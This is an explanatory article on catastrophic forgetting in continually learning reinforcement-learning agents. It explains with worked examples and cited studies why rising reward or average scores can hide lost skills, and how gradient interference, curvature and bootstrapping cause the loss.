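# Catastrophic forgetting in continually learning reinforcement-learning agents, and why rising reward can hide it

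## What does it mean for a learning agent to forget?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large drop in a learning system's performance on an earlier task when it learns something new. Artificial neural networks are prone to it because they store what they learn in one shared set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training on new material changes weights that the old material depended on.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent can forget an old task without any visible sign, because it earns rewards only from its current task, and those rewards don't measure how well it can still do the old one.

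The problem matters most where conditions keep changing after training begins. A robot's parts wear, and a delivery vehicle meets streets that its designers never simulated. Retraining from scratch after every change is expensive, so engineers want one agent to keep learning for as long as it is in service. Researchers call this continual, or sometimes lifelong, reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often use the two names interchangeably, though "lifelong" work tends to stress quick adaptation and "continual" work tends to stress not forgetting.

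### How the agent learns

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated car that has to learn to park. The program that controls the car is the agent. Everything else, including the bays, the obstacles and the car's physics, is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and chooses an action, such as how far to turn the wheel. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. Here the reward rises as the car's position and heading get closer to the target bay's, and a collision brings a penalty. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the car reaches its bay, crashes or runs out of time.

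The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, so changing the policy means changing the network's weights. The agent learns by trying actions, without being shown the correct ones. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

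"More reward" here means reward over a whole stretch of behaviour. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time t as

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and the same reward after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the formula slightly favours a car that parks briskly. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. For an agent whose interaction never ends, researchers often use the average reward per step in place of a sum.

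The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there on. Value can differ a lot from immediate reward. A car halfway through reversing into a parking bay may be collecting very little reward, yet its state has a high value because the car is only a few moves from being parked.

Algorithms differ in which experience they can learn from, and this affects forgetting. An on-policy algorithm, such as the widely used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), learns only from experience that the current policy has just produced, and discards that experience after each round of updates. It does this because each update estimates how to improve the current policy, and data from an older policy can make that estimate misleading. An off-policy algorithm, such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), can also learn from actions that a different policy chose, including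 earlier versions of the agent's own policy.

That makes it possible to keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the algorithm draws random batches to train on again. Each transition consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Murphy gives two reasons for using a buffer: each transition can serve for many updates, and random draws steady the training by breaking up the correlation between neighbouring moments. Neither reason concerns old tasks, but an agent whose buffer still contains last week's parking attempts keeps training on last week's bays, so the buffer also works as a kind of memory. This memory is usually limited, because the typical buffer is a queue in which new transitions push out the oldest. The SAC agent's buffer in the parking experiments had room for a million transitions.

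### A changing world as a sequence of tasks

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes a fixed environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same probability of each outcome and the same expected reward. Continual reinforcement learning drops that assumption. In Pan and colleagues' most general version, the available states and actions, the rewards, the dynamics, and what the agent can observe may all change over time.

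Most experiments divide time into stretches, hold the environment fixed within each stretch, and change it only at the boundaries. Each fixed environment, together with its reward, is called a task. Nolle and colleagues used four tasks: perpendicular bays, diagonal bays at 25°, diagonal bays at 50°, and parallel bays. They trained the agent for 500,000 steps on each task before starting the next. Only the angle of the bays changed. They chose tasks so similar that one might expect an agent to learn all four in turn without trouble.

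The switch from one bay angle to the next is abrupt, but other changes are gradual. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) mentions robots whose mass and dynamics shift through wear and tear. There is no moment when one task stops and another starts, so a researcher who describes the process as a sequence of tasks has to decide where to divide it.

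A learning agent may also meet the same task again. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which Atari video games appeared in random order and the same game could come back several times. A lost skill lowers the agent's reward, and so shows up in the reward record, only if the old task returns.

The order of the data causes this forgetting. If the simulator instead picked one of the four bay types at random for every episode, the mixture would stay the same throughout training, and each round of training could adjust the weights for all four together. Researchers call this multi-task learning. It avoids the kind of forgetting that a sequence causes, but it requires access to every task throughout training, which an agent at work in a changing world does not have.

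### Forgetting and transfer

To find out whether an agent has forgotten an old task, an experimenter has to test the agent on that task again. Experimenters usually pause training at intervals, run the current policy on each task without updating it, and record the scores. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did this with every game in their set, regardless of which one the agent was training on.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues define catastrophic forgetting as a network's abrupt loss of knowledge, and Pan and colleagues define it as a significant decline in performance, but neither definition includes a threshold for how large the drop must be. An agent that goes from parking nearly every time to hardly ever parking has clearly forgotten catastrophically, but whether a fall of ten or twenty percentage points counts is a matter of judgement.

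Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. When it is negative, the agent has forgotten. It can also be positive, as when practice in diagonal parking bays makes a car better at the perpendicular ones it learned earlier. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on later tasks. Researchers use that term for two different things, and an agent could have either without the other. Nolle and colleagues mean the skill an agent already has on a task before it trains on it. Pan and colleagues, using a definition from common benchmarks, mean how efficiently the agent learns the new task compared with an agent that trains on that task alone.

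A low score on an old task shows that the agent cannot do the task now, but something useful may still remain in the weights. Psychologists have long tested for this in people by timing how quickly they relearn, and they call the time saved "savings". *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the same test to neural networks. Networks that seemed to have lost their old material completely could often relearn it very quickly. Later studies also found deeper losses.

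French also reports a case in rats that is close to reinforcement learning. The rats learned to press a lever for food after a wait of 40 seconds, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They relearned the 40-second wait no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, so they showed no savings. Rats that had practised both delays side by side could later switch between them quickly.

### What can pass for forgetting

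Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with forgetting, partly because both appear in agents that have been learning for a long time. Plasticity is the ability to keep learning new things. A parking agent that has lost it may still park perfectly in the old bays but make little progress on the next kind. A researcher can detect this loss by training a fresh network on the new task and comparing its progress with the agent's, but not by testing the agent on the old task. Pan and colleagues report that plasticity loss has become an important concern in deep reinforcement learning in its own right.

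Attempts to prevent forgetting can also make a network learn new tasks poorly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a different fixed scrambling of the pixels for each task. In one condition, they penalised every weight equally for moving away from its old value. The network kept much more of its first task but could not learn the second one properly. It may still have been able to learn without the penalty, but the poor score on the new task alone does not show whether the penalty held the network back or the network had lost its ability to learn.

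An agent may also never have learned the task. In Nolle and colleagues' experiments, all three algorithms struggled with parallel parking even when they trained on nothing else, and PPO levelled off at about 60% success after a million steps. Much of the trouble came from the reward formula, which treated a car facing the "wrong" way in a parallel bay as 180° off target, even though it had parked just as well as one facing the other way. The agent learned the task only after the researchers corrected the formula and retuned the training settings. So a poor score on parallel parking at the end of a long sequence would not by itself be evidence of forgetting. One would also need the score from just after training on that task, to know how much skill the agent had to lose.

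Finally, reward may drop at the switch because the new task is harder. Parallel parking takes more manoeuvring than the other three kinds, so a car that moves on to it will probably succeed less often at first, and perhaps permanently. The drop reflects performance only in the new bays, and the agent might still park in the old ones as well as ever. The useful comparison is with the score an agent reaches when it trains on the harder task alone.

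### From addition tables to Atari games

The term goes back to research on connectionist networks, the neural networks that psychologists of the 1980s used as models of the mind. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the 17 that involve a two. As French recounts, correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the second. After five more rounds the figure was 1%, and by round 15 it was zero. People forget more gradually, as Barnes and Underwood found in a 1959 experiment in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned items in another family of network models, and none of the modifications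 he tried solved the problem. Both papers showed a severe form of what theorists already called the stability-plasticity dilemma, a term that Zuffer and colleagues trace to Carpenter and Grossberg in 1987. The dilemma is that a memory has to be open to new input without losing what it already holds. The shared weights that cause the forgetting also let a network generalise from one example to another, so a designer cannot simply remove them.

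Deep reinforcement learning has the same problem because it uses the same kind of networks. By 2015 an algorithm called the deep Q-network (DQN) could learn many Atari games from screen images and beat human players at some of them, but it learned each game separately. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a single agent on ten games in turn. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, and the agent was never able to play more than one game at a time. The games weren't too hard for the algorithm, since all ten came from a pool of 19 that a DQN could play at human level when trained on each alone. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier games, and with it the agent learned several. Earlier researchers had enlarged the network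 for new tasks, or trained a separate network for each task and then combined them, whereas this study kept to a single network of fixed size.

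## Why can reward keep rising while old skills are lost?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept testing their Atari agent on all ten games, which is how they knew it was forgetting. Its training reward came only from the game it was playing at the time. A small made-up example shows how much the test scores and the training reward can differ.

### An agent with three tasks

An agent trains for 100 episodes on task A, then 100 on task B, then 100 on task C. It receives a reward of 1 for each successful episode and 0 for each failed one. After each phase, the experimenter pauses training and tests the agent on all three tasks. Researchers record the results in a score matrix R, where R[i,j] is the score on task j just after training on task i. For instance, R[C,A] is the score on A just after training on C.

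| Time of test | Task A | Task B | Task C | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| After B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| After C | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

During training, the agent succeeded in 50% of its episodes on A, 60% on B and 70% on C. These figures are lower than the scores at the end of each phase because they include the weaker early attempts. Cumulative reward was therefore 50 after A, 110 after B and 180 after C, so the curve got steeper with each task.

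Yet the agent's success on A ended at 0.45, half its best score, and its success on B fell from 0.90 to 0.70. Both declines happened during training on C, the phase with the highest reward. Earlier, training on B had raised success on A from 0.80 to 0.90.

### Reward comes only from the present task

The agent attempts no episodes of A while it trains on C, so its skill at A cannot affect the reward it collects. If that skill had stayed at 0.90 or dropped to zero, cumulative reward would still have been 180.

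The parking experiments showed the same pattern. When Nolle and colleagues switched their PPO agent from perpendicular bays to 25° diagonal ones, its success in the new bays rose while its success in the old ones fell sharply. They could see the fall only because they tested the agent in all four kinds of bay throughout.

One might try to repair the reward record by giving the agent credit for the skills it has already shown. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did this when they trained language models to fix bugs in real software projects. Their pool held 7,500 tasks, and an attempt earned 1 if the project's tests passed afterwards. Once a model solved a task in all eight attempts of one round, the task left the pool for good, which freed training time for tasks the model had not yet mastered. The remaining pool got harder as a result. To keep this from dragging the average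 down, the researchers counted every retired task as a success:

adjusted reward = [m + (D − m)·r̄] / D

Here D is the number of tasks in the original pool, m is the number retired so far, and r̄ is the average reward on the tasks still in use.

The formula is accurate only if the model can still solve every retired task. The smaller of the two models, with 4 billion parameters, could not. Between training steps 250 and 450, its success rate on a separate set of test problems fell from 64.2% to 55.6%, while its adjusted reward fell only from 0.636 to 0.614. Of that 0.614, 0.48 was credit for retired tasks.

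The researchers then tested two saved versions of the model, without further training, on 900 retired tasks, 300 from each of three sources. The version from step 350 scored about 0.95, and the version from step 500 scored about 0.85. The score at step 350 rules out the simpler explanation that the tasks had been retired by luck. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of solving it eight times in a row, but a set of tasks retired that way would have scored well below 0.95 at step 350.

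Some of the later decline came from malformed or cut-off output, which may not reflect any lost knowledge of how to fix bugs. Attempts that ended this way received a reward of −1, and on one of the sources their number rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200. That increase could account for up to four of the ten points lost there.

### A running total hides even a collapse

If no episode's total reward is negative, cumulative reward can never fall, no matter what the agent forgets. If the agent in the example had succeeded in only 10% of its episodes on C, its total would still have risen from 110 to 120. On a chart, the line would have flattened a little without turning down. If rewards can be negative, as when the parking car has a collision, the total can fall, but only because of what happens in the current bays.

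The average reward over the agent's whole life, which is the total divided by the number of episodes, can fall. In the example, it rises from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.60, but the bad run on C would have lowered it to 0.40. The average changes slowly because it includes every earlier episode, and it doesn't measure how well the agent would now perform tasks it no longer attempts.

### Gains can outweigh losses in an average

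Testing the agent on every task avoids the sampling problem, but averaging the results can hide the loss again. In the example, the mean over all three tasks rises at every test. During the last phase, C gains 0.70 while A and B together lose 0.65. The net gain of 0.05, divided by three tasks, raises the mean from 0.68 to 0.70.

It matters which tasks go into the average. Pan and colleagues give a common alternative, the mean over only the tasks the agent has met so far. In the example, this average rises from 0.80 to 0.90, then drops to 0.70 in the last phase. However, an agent that forgot nothing and kept A and B at 0.90 would also end at 0.70 if it reached only 0.30 on C.

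*CFA* (2026), a study of language models after reinforcement learning, addresses the problem by averaging only the worst results. It measures the relative change in score on each of a set of benchmarks outside the training domain, then reports the mean of the k largest declines for every value of k. When k equals the number of benchmarks, this is the ordinary mean. For the three-task agent, the relative changes between the end of B and the end of C are −50% for A, −22% for B and +280% for C. The ordinary mean is a 69% gain, but the worst result is a 50% loss and the worst two average a 36% loss. The ordinary mean is especially high here because C's low starting score makes its relative gain large.

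A total score over thousands of tasks can also hide losses. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) tracked a 3-billion-parameter language model, trained to use tools and answer questions over several turns, across a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The final checkpoint solved 2,808 tasks, but 4,553 tasks were each solved by at least three checkpoints. The final checkpoint therefore failed at least 1,745 tasks that the model had solved repeatedly.

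Some of that gap may be chance, if the model's answers vary from one try to the next. An unchanging model with a 40% chance of solving each task on each try would solve about 83% of the tasks at least three times over ten checkpoints. The comparison is good evidence that the final total leaves something out, but it probably overstates how much the model lost.

### Later tasks may pay more

So far every success has given the same reward. If a success on C gave a reward of 10, the last phase would add 700 to the total instead of 70, with no change in what the agent could do. An agent that succeeded in only 10% of its episodes on C would receive 100 there, compared with 60 on B. Its total reward would rise faster while it did poorly on C and lost its skill at the old tasks.

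The usual way to keep a game with big scores from swamping the others is to rescale returns. *CORA* (2021), a set of benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning, divides changes in a task's return by the absolute value of the largest return the agent reached on that task. Rescaling cannot help if the reward is a poor measure of the skill. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) notes that a higher reward does not necessarily mean more completed tasks, and in one of its environments it measures forgetting by success rate instead.

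### Quick relearning and smoothing

Forgetting an old task reduces reward if the task returns. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) compared training methods by average reward per step since the start of training. Its agents cycled repeatedly through three tasks in DeepMind Lab, a collection of 3D game environments. An agent that had forgotten a task earned less when the task returned, which lowered its average.

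How much forgetting lowers the average reward depends on how fast the agent relearns. Suppose task A returns after C for another 100 episodes. The agent starts at 0.45, climbs steadily to 0.90 over the first ten episodes and stays there. It collects about 88 successes, where an agent that had kept its skill would have collected 90. The agent had lost half its skill at A, but its average over all 400 episodes is 0.669 instead of 0.675. Two extra failures hardly matter in a video game, but for a self-driving car they might be collisions.

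Smoothing makes the dip even harder to see. Each episode scores either zero or one, so researchers usually plot a moving average. If the agent had been succeeding 95% of the time over the last 50 episodes of C, a 50-episode moving average would never drop below 85% after the switch back to A, even though the agent's real success rate at the switch was 45%.

The same thing can happen to scores from separate tests. On the Procgen video games, *CORA* tests the agent every 250,000 steps and averages the scores over a rolling window of 20 tests. That window covers about five million steps, as long as the agent trains on each game before moving to the next. This averaging would heavily blur a sharp fall followed by a quick recovery.

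Some measures of forgetting can also miss the loss. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* compares average reward over 20 episodes at the end of one visit to a task with the same average at the start of the next visit. If the agent keeps learning during those 20 episodes, the example gives 0.80 for the end of the first visit to A and 0.79 for the start of the second, which looks like almost perfect memory. A single test at the end of the second visit would give 0.90 and wouldn't show the fall. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) criticizes a transfer measure for comparing performance only at the end of training, which misses any forgetting along the way.

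### Separating the gain from the loss

An average mixes what an agent has learned with what it has lost, but a little algebra can separate them. For each task j, let m_j(0) be the starting score, m_j(t) the current score, and m*_j(t) the best score in any test so far, including the first. Adding and subtracting the best score leaves the change in score as it was:

m_j(t) − m_j(0) = [m*_j(t) − m_j(0)] − [m*_j(t) − m_j(t)]

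Averaging over the tasks gives

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

an identity that Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, introduced for language models, with prompts in place of tasks. Attained gain is how far the best scores exceed the starting scores. Unrecovered loss is how far the current scores lie below the best ones. For the three-task agent at the end of C:

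| Task | Start | Best | Current | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.917 | 0.70 | 0.867 | 0.217 | 0.65 |

The bottom row confirms the identity: 0.65 = 0.867 − 0.217.

Attained gain can never fall, because it counts the best scores reached so far. It was 0.317 after A, 0.633 after B and 0.867 after C. Unrecovered loss was zero until the last phase, when it rose to 0.217. Training on C added 0.233 to the attained gain, but forgetting cancelled 93% of that. The mean score rose only from 0.68 to 0.70, and it would look the same if the agent had simply learned very little in that phase.

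A positive net gain means only that the attained gain is larger than the unrecovered loss. It puts almost no limit on the loss itself. An agent could reach a perfect score on all three tasks, drop to 0.06 on each, and still have a net gain of 0.01 despite an unrecovered loss of 0.94.

A high current mean score limits how much an agent can have forgotten. If no score can exceed 1, the average unrecovered loss cannot exceed 1 minus the current mean. With a mean of 0.70, the average loss is at most 0.30, but across three tasks that adds up to 0.90, enough to take one task from a perfect score down to 0.10. The limit constrains each task less as the number of tasks grows. An agent with a mean of 0.95 over twenty tasks may have completely lost one. However, an agent that climbed to 0.70 on every task and never slipped would also have a mean of 0.70.

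### Falling reward without forgetting

Conversely, falling reward can be mistaken for forgetting when the new task is simply harder, as with parallel parking. The bug-fixing models had a version of this problem, which is why Liu and colleagues adjusted the reward. For the smaller model, the plain average over tasks still in the pool fell from 0.437 at step 250 to 0.258 at step 450. About an eighth of the original pool was retired during that time. If the model was already solving all of those tasks at step 250, removing them would by itself have lowered the average to about 0.30. The plain average could therefore exaggerate the decline on the tasks still in use. The adjusted average missed the decline on the retired tasks.

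A second model with 9 billion parameters was trained on the same pool under the same rule. It had retired 41% of the tasks by step 350, compared with 44% for the smaller model, so its pool was getting harder at a similar rate. But it scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on its own retired tasks at both step 350 and step 500. A shrinking, increasingly difficult pool was therefore not enough on its own to cause forgetting. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to retain so many mastered tasks while it learned the rest, but a comparison of two models cannot settle this.

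### What recent reviews say

Zuffer and colleagues call average expected cumulative reward the standard measure of performance in reinforcement learning. They consider it useful for tracking an agent's progress but inadequate for continual learning, because the reward function and the difficulty may change from task to task. They are right, but reward can hide forgetting even without those changes. In the three-task example, every success earns the same reward, and the reward record would not show the loss of A even if all the tasks were equally hard.

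The review's list of measures still includes reward during training. Under "average performance" it gives the average reward on a task while the agent trains on it for non-robotic environments, and the average success rate across all tasks for robots. In the example, the first would be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three tasks, and the second would be 0.70 at the end. Neither would show what happened to A, and the review lists forgetting and transfer as separate measures. It also recommends plotting a test curve for each task alongside the training curve, which makes a decline on an old task easy to see.

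Pan and colleagues similarly keep return and success rate on each task as the basic measurements, and recommend separate statistics for average performance, forgetting and transfer. They use the term "lifelong adaptation" for an experimental design, common in the field's early years, that evaluates the agent only on new tasks. Under that design, the three-task agent would finish with a score of 0.95, and the results would not show its losses on A and B.

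Neither review rejects reward as an objective, and *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* argues that long-run average reward, under a limit on computation, is the right one. Reward can be the right objective and still be a poor measure of which skills an agent has kept. Retesting the agent on old tasks measures this directly and is easy in a simulator, but *CORA* acknowledges that an agent operating in the real world would not stop for such tests.

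## What makes learning a new task damage an old skill?

The agent in the three-task example lost half its skill at A while training on C, although nothing in that training penalised success at A. The loss was a side effect of updating the shared weights to raise reward on C. Researchers call it interference when an update improves performance on some data and harms it on other data.

### One step that helps B and harms A

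Take a policy with only two weights. Each task has an objective, J, which is the return the policy can expect there. It also has a gradient, g, which lists how fast J rises as each weight increases. Training on task B moves the weights θ a small distance along B's gradient:

θ_new = θ + α·g_B

where α is the step size. For a small step, the effect on task A is about

change in J_A ≈ α·(g_A · g_B)

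The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results.

Let g_A = (1, −2), g_B = (2, 3) and α = 0.01. A step of αg_B raises the first weight by 0.02, which adds 0.02 to A's objective, and the second by 0.03, which subtracts 0.06. A's objective therefore falls by 0.04, while B's rises by 0.01 × (2² + 3²) = 0.13. The sum of the two objectives rises by 0.09.

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) calls interference constructive when this dot product is positive, meaning practice on B also improves A, and destructive when it is negative.

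An algorithm that had stored g_A could avoid most of this loss. It would subtract the part of B's gradient that points against g_A, leaving (2.8, 1.4), whose dot product with g_A is zero. B would then gain 0.098 instead of 0.13, and A would lose almost nothing. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that the damage remaining after such a step is proportional to α². These small losses can still add up over many training steps.

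### Damage after the old task has converged

If the agent has trained on A until no small change in the weights would improve its performance, the gradient g_A is close to zero. Its dot product with B's gradient is then also close to zero, so the first step on B barely affects performance on A. The agent can still lose the skill as further training on B keeps moving the weights.

How much A suffers now depends on curvature, meaning how sharply performance falls as the weights move away from their best values. If δ is the total change in the weights since training on A ended,

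loss on A ≈ ½·δᵀHδ

where H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature in every direction. Suppose the curvature is 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, and B's gradient stays at (2, 3). One step moves the weights by (0.02, 0.03) and costs A 0.0047. Ten steps move them by (0.2, 0.3) and cost A 0.47, a hundred times as much. A's gradient was zero only at the starting point. Once the weights have drifted, it points back towards that point, and every further step on B works against it.

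In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derived this formula for forgetting and an upper limit of half the largest curvature times the squared distance moved. In the example the limit is 0.65, which A would lose if all the movement were along the second weight. It would lose only 0.065 if the weights moved the same distance along the first. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) applies the same reasoning to pretrained models, where forgetting depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights and on the curvature in that direction.

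Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the curvature account on recognising handwritten digits with scrambled pixels. They compared ordinary training with settings that favour flatter solutions, such as a learning rate that shrinks over time. Using those settings on both tasks cut forgetting to about a twelfth of its level under ordinary training. Using them on only the first task cut forgetting by three quarters, and using them on only the second cut it by about a third. These results fit the curvature account, but the settings also tend to shorten the distance the weights travel, so the experiment does not separate the effects of curvature and distance.

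The amount of forgetting also depends on the new task. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) held the first task fixed and found that forgetting varied a lot with the choice of the second. The curvature around the first solution was the same each time, so it could not explain the difference. The size of the first gradient on the new task was strongly correlated with how much the network later forgot.

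Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained small image classifiers on two-class tasks and measured how much of the damage to A came from its remaining gradient and how much from curvature. On three sets of tasks, where the networks had reached 97–99% accuracy, A's gradient was only 2–7% as large as B's. Twenty steps into training on B, curvature accounted for 65–90% of the estimated damage. A fourth network had reached only 78% accuracy. When each task had its own outputs, that network's remaining gradient on A was 94% as large as B's and caused 57% of the damage.

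Reinforcement-learning agents often leave a task half learned, as the parking agents did with parallel bays, so the plain dot product may matter more for them than for a well-trained classifier. However, Kwapong did not test agents.

In the same study, forgetting depended heavily on whether the tasks shared outputs. The digit classifiers lost an average of 1.3 percentage points on the old task when each task had its own outputs, and 35 points when all tasks used the same two outputs. In one run with shared outputs, accuracy on the old task dropped from 99% to about 16%, well below the 50% that guessing would have scored.

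### A lost skill stops producing its own training data

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement learning an extreme case of the conflict between learning and retention, because every change in an agent's policy changes the data that follow. A classifier, by contrast, receives the same training images whatever it predicts.

Suppose a game-playing agent plays the second level well, and an update on experience from the first level damages that skill. The agent then dies sooner on the second level, so it collects less experience there and makes fewer of the updates that would repair the skill. If the damaging update also makes it worse at the first level, it may stop reaching the second level.

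Language models can get stuck in a similar way. In a common training method, the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts and a 1% chance of success on each, this happens 92% of the time. The model also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds, which happens 92% of the time if its chance of success on each attempt is 99%. Training therefore does little to maintain a mastered skill until the model has started to get worse at it.

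Shen and colleagues tested whether the order in which reinforcement learning generates data is itself harmful. They saved the successful solutions from runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and programming, then trained two fresh copies of each starting model to imitate them, one with the solutions in their original order and the other with the same solutions shuffled.

In all six combinations of model and subject, training in the original order led to higher attained gain but also to more unrecovered loss, by 1.8 to 8.1 percentage points. The final success rate was lower with the original order in four of the six. Neither copy chose its own data, so the experiment shows the effect of the order but not of the full loop, in which forgetting would change what the model practised next.

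Learning from one's own behaviour can also protect old skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) and *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) both found that language models lost less of their earlier ability when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained on supplied answers. *RL's Razor* attributes this to reinforcement learning's tendency to find solutions close to the original policy. Small changes make an agent less likely to lose a skill, but they don't give it practice at a skill it has already lost.

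### Old data disappear and errors spread

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO keeps no old data, so nothing pulls the weights back when it moves to a new task.

A replay buffer delays forgetting. The SAC parking agent's buffer held two tasks' worth of experience, so at the end of the second task, half of it came from the first. During the third task, each new transition replaced one from the first, so the agent would start the fourth task with no stored experience of the first.

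Value estimates add another difficulty. In supervised learning, the correct label for an old example stays correct when the network changes. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms instead train the value of a state towards

r + γ·V(next state)

where V is the network's own estimate. Researchers call this bootstrapping. If interference wrongly lowers one state's value by 10, and γ is 0.99, the target for the state before it falls by 9.9. As the error works its way back, a state ten steps earlier ends up about 9 too low. A policy that relies on these estimates will avoid that part of the environment, so the agent won't collect the experience that would correct them.

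*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls unintended changes of this kind in the outputs of value and policy networks "churn". It finds that churn in value networks depends on how strongly the network links different states and on the size of the errors that training is correcting. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points to results from the 1990s showing that bootstrapping from off-policy data can fail to reach the correct values even with linear functions, so the instability doesn't require a deep network.

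Bootstrapping can reduce the benefits of sharing weights as well as increase interference. On three Atari games, Bengio and colleagues found that networks trained towards fixed, accurate values at one moment of play also improved at neighbouring moments. With bootstrapped targets, this benefit was more than ten times smaller, and the networks seemed to be memorising moments separately.

The dot product is also an imperfect measure during training. *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends measuring how much an update changes the errors on a sample of stored transitions. This takes less compute than calculating gradients for all of them and includes the curvature effects that the dot product leaves out.

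### Two ways to lose a skill before using it

An agent can forget a skill from earlier training before it has a chance to use that skill. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) studied pretrained agents as they trained on a larger task. They divided the task into "close" states, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" states, which it can reach only through the close ones.

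In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent is good at the far states but has never learned the close ones. While it learns the close ones, interference destroys what it knew about the far ones. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that was good at both. Its small errors add up, so it rarely reaches the far states. For example, an agent that makes the right move 99% of the time gets through 100 moves without a mistake only 37% of the time. The cloned agent's skill in the far states then decays while training corrects its early mistakes.

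Both gaps appear in a problem with two states, 0 and 1. A single number, θ, controls the policy. In state 0, the agent moves to state 1 with probability θ. In state 1, it stays with probability f, which also depends on θ. Each step that ends in state 1 earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best possible return is 10.

For the state coverage gap, f = 2|θ − 0.5|. Staying in state 0 gives a reward of 0, and falling back from state 1 to state 0 gives a reward of −1. Pretraining took place only in state 1 and left θ at 0, so f is 1 and the agent never leaves state 1. But if it starts in state 0, it also stays there, so its return is 0.

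Fine-tuning from state 0 raises θ, and every increase of 0.01 in the chance of leaving state 0 lowers the chance of staying in state 1 by 0.02. Training stops at θ = 0.11, where the return from state 0 is 2.22. A policy with θ = 1 would earn 10, but gradient ascent doesn't reach it because the return drops along the way, to 0.34 at θ = 0.5. By the time training stops, the return from starting in state 1 has fallen from 10 to about 3.3, but the training curve would show only the rise from 0 to 2.22.

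Showing the imperfect cloning gap requires a different f and different rewards. Staying in state 0 now earns 0.99 per step, almost as much as state 1, and falling back to state 0 earns nothing. The expert has θ = 1 and a return of 10. A copy with θ = 0.95 has a return of 9.58. Training this copy moves θ away from the expert's value, down to 0.08, and raises the return to 9.93, even though the agent's chance of moving to state 1 falls from 95% to 8%. Training a copy with θ = 0.98 would have recovered the expert's policy. The first copy's final return is only 0.07 below the expert's, but the example shows that a small copying error can determine which skill the agent keeps.

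A third toy problem shows the role of shared weights. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to carry it home. It observes −c on the way out and +c on the way back. On both legs, its chance of stepping right depends on w × observation + b. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained the agent on the walk home.

The agent can learn to go left on the way home mainly through the weight w or mainly through the constant b. A negative w gives "left" on the way home and "right" on the way out, because the observation changes sign, so the two phases conflict little. A negative b gives "left" in both phases. The agent then has to raise b to learn to fetch the apple, which undoes what it learned about walking home. The smaller c was, the more the agent relied on b and the more it forgot. A longer walk to the apple also increased forgetting, because the agent reached the second phase less often.

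### Games and robots

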